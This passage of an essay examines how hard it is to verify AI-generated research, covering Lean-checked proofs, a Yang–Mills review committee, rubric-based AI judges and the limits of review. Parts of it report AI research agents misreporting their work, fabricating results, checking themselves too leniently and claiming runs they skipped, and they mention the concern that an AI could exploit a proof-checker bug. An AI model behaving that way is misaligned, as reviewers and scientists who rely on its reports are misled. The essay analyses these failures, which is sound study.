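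Running the code can be difficult too. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that could make it accept a false proof, and sceptics worry that an AI might exploit another such bug. The post's author has no reason to think OpenAI's proofs would fail further tests, but says nobody has run those tests systematically.

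A proof checker cannot show whether a result is worth having. The Association for Human Mathematics complains in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". They have a point, because people still have to understand a proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere.

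People also need to check that a proof credits its sources, since a proof can be valid without naming anyone whose ideas it uses. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that critics had already accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier results. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

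### One committee for one proof

Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the company arranged outside expert groups for this result and two others. Each group had to understand and verify the proof, explain it to others, check what earlier work it drew on, and decide how to release it.

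The physicist David Gross chairs the five-member Yang–Mills group. According to the physics blog 4gravitons, Gross won a Nobel prize and made an important discovery about Yang–Mills theory, but isn't known for this kind of mathematics. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving it. It makes sense to include both kinds of expert, because the group has to understand what physicists mean by the theory and be able to read the mathematics.

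The committee could rely on Lean to check the individual steps of the proof. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the hard question was whether the proved theorem was the one announced. Douglas and colleagues therefore compared the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal one.

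The committee found two problems that running Lean again would not have revealed. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. OpenAI had also not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof relied.

The committee kept the proof private while it worked, which caused controversy. It argued that a short, fixed delay lets readers get a result along with an account of what it establishes. But a delay also prevents outsiders from helping to find mistakes. On November 25 the committee said it still thought checking before release was valuable, but that the group applying a policy on delays shouldn't also set it. That day it released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. This was a sensible compromise for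 a proof, because an unassessed proof is unlikely to hurt anyone. A hospital couldn't do the same with medical advice, because patients could be harmed by following advice that was wrong.

This kind of review is hard to scale. The committee took about a month to check one submission, with Lean checking the logic. Giving each of the 372 problems its own committee of five would require filling 1,860 places. The committee is recruiting more experts and has offered to look at other people's work on the subject, but it can't promise to review every submission.

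### Rubrics for research that nobody has done

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to make open-ended research easier to judge by having scientists set the requirements in advance. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers and described what a successful one must achieve. An AI turned these descriptions into detailed rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task instructions. Nine AI agents then attempted all 15 projects. An automated judge, GPT-6 Astra, scored each paper along with its code and logs.

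None of the 135 papers met every requirement, and 114 failed the rubric for honesty and reliability. In 90 cases the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't. Reviewers need the code and logs to detect these faults, but they don't need to know whether the scientific idea is any good. A team that receives only a finished paper may find nothing wrong with it.

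To test the rubrics, Lee and colleagues gave the original authors three AI-written follow-ups each, without revealing which agent had written them. They then split the authors' comments into separate criticisms. For each criticism, they checked whether the rubric covered it and, if so, whether the judge agreed.

| Question for the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, if covered | Covered and agreed |
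|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it close to the original paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The judge's agreement with the scientists was perfect on what they had specified but fell to about half on overall quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same paper's use of earlier work as substantive because it included comparisons, but did not detect that they failed to support the argument.

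The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the comparison counted only criticisms, so a judge that found fault with everything would also have scored well. The study doesn't show how often the judge would reject work that a scientist would accept. And since no paper met every requirement, nobody knows whether a paper that did would be good science. For now, these rubrics are more useful for rejecting bad papers than for approving good ones.

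### Checking as a bottleneck

The agents took about 14 hours on average to produce each paper, and the automated judge took about 28 minutes to assess it. In much of science, though, checking a result takes longer than producing it. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

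*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But they also said they were already spending substantial time verifying AI outputs and had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

These are scientists' own estimates, in a study led by a company that sells AI. A longer list of untested ideas isn't necessarily bad, since a scientist with 50 ideas can choose better ones to test than a scientist with five. But the survey supports the view that producing work faster moves the delay to checking it.

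*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT by asking it to clarify, check or revise its output. They did so more often when a task required more expertise. They could also have checked answers outside the chat, so the other two-thirds did not necessarily go unchecked.

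### Five ways to cope

Some common responses to scarce review help with only one of the two problems.

| Response | Too much output | Output too hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable output | Helps | Helps if someone can say exactly what counts as correct |
| Triage by importance | Helps | Doesn't help |
| AI-assisted review | Helps | Helps a little, but the AI reviewer is hard to test |
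| Independent repetition | Adds work | Helps if the attempts make different mistakes |
| Producing less | Helps | Helps only by giving experts more time |

**Machine-checkable output** is the best option where it exists, but it requires a definition of a correct result that is precise enough for a computer. Nobody can write that definition for a good reply to a worried patient. A hospital can still require the AI to link each dose to the patient's record and each recommendation to a line in a guideline. Code could then check the dose, and a clinician could quickly check the recommendation. These checks would not catch omissions, such as failing to ask whether the patient is pregnant.

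Even in mathematics, people have to build definitions carefully. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warns that a badly done one would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library can affect every later result that uses it.

**Triage** means spending scarce expert time on the most important work. It depends on someone being able to recognise which work is important before checking it properly. Mathematicians can start with famous problems and papers that many others depend on. Triage is harder for a hospital, because a dangerous message can look routine.

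In research, experts' preferences can distort the ranking. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. A panel with those tastes might leave the most original work unread. The panel should label whatever it skips as unreviewed, as the Yang–Mills committee did, so that nobody mistakes it for work that passed.

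**AI-assisted review** can cover far more work than experts can, but a team normally tests an automated judge against experts' labels, which nobody can supply if no expert can judge the work. In the study by Evans, automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on the scientists' ratings came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers, but that training also depended on people who could judge the ideas.

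An AI checking its own work is a particularly weak safeguard. Lee and colleagues examined 64 of the agents' attempts and found that the agents checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used the same schedule to check that it had finished and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

An AI reviewer is more useful when it points to a specific mistake, such as the line where a sign changes. An expert who couldn't have found the mistake may still be able to confirm it. Planted errors can test an AI reviewer too, but only on the kinds of error people know how to plant.

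**Independent repetition** means having separate people or systems attempt the same problem, then comparing their answers. This relies on them not making the same mistake, which is doubtful for AI models trained on similar text. Asking one model several times is weaker still. When Lee and colleagues ran two judges four times each on 52 papers, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. They point out that a consistent judge can still disagree with experts. Disagreement between attempts is more useful than agreement because it identifies work that needs a closer look.

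Laboratories can repeat an experiment with different staff and equipment. This provides stronger evidence than asking another model, but it may take months. A hospital can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so it has to compare groups of patients.

**Producing less** is an option only if the producer can wait. OpenAI could have released its manuscripts in batches, starting with those whose Lean statements someone had compared with the papers. Mathematicians would have received some useful results later, but nobody's health depended on those results. Limits are already being discussed elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) included a preprint cap at arXiv, where many researchers post papers before publication, in that week's news.

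A limit works less well when one organisation can't control the total. If OpenAI posted fewer manuscripts, other companies could still post theirs. A hospital can limit AI drafts to the number its clinicians can check, but patients will keep writing, and someone has to answer the remaining messages.

None of these responses would tell the hospital whether the proposed treatment for a rare disease works. The hospital could ask specialists elsewhere, who might find a fatal flaw in the reasoning. If they couldn't, researchers would have to test the treatment, first in the laboratory and then, if it seemed safe enough, in a small trial with volunteers. A trial can show whether patients improve even if nobody fully understands why the AI suggested the treatment. But trials are slow and can hurt people, so if an AI proposed 100 such treatments, the hospital would have too many to test and no experts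 who could tell which ones work.
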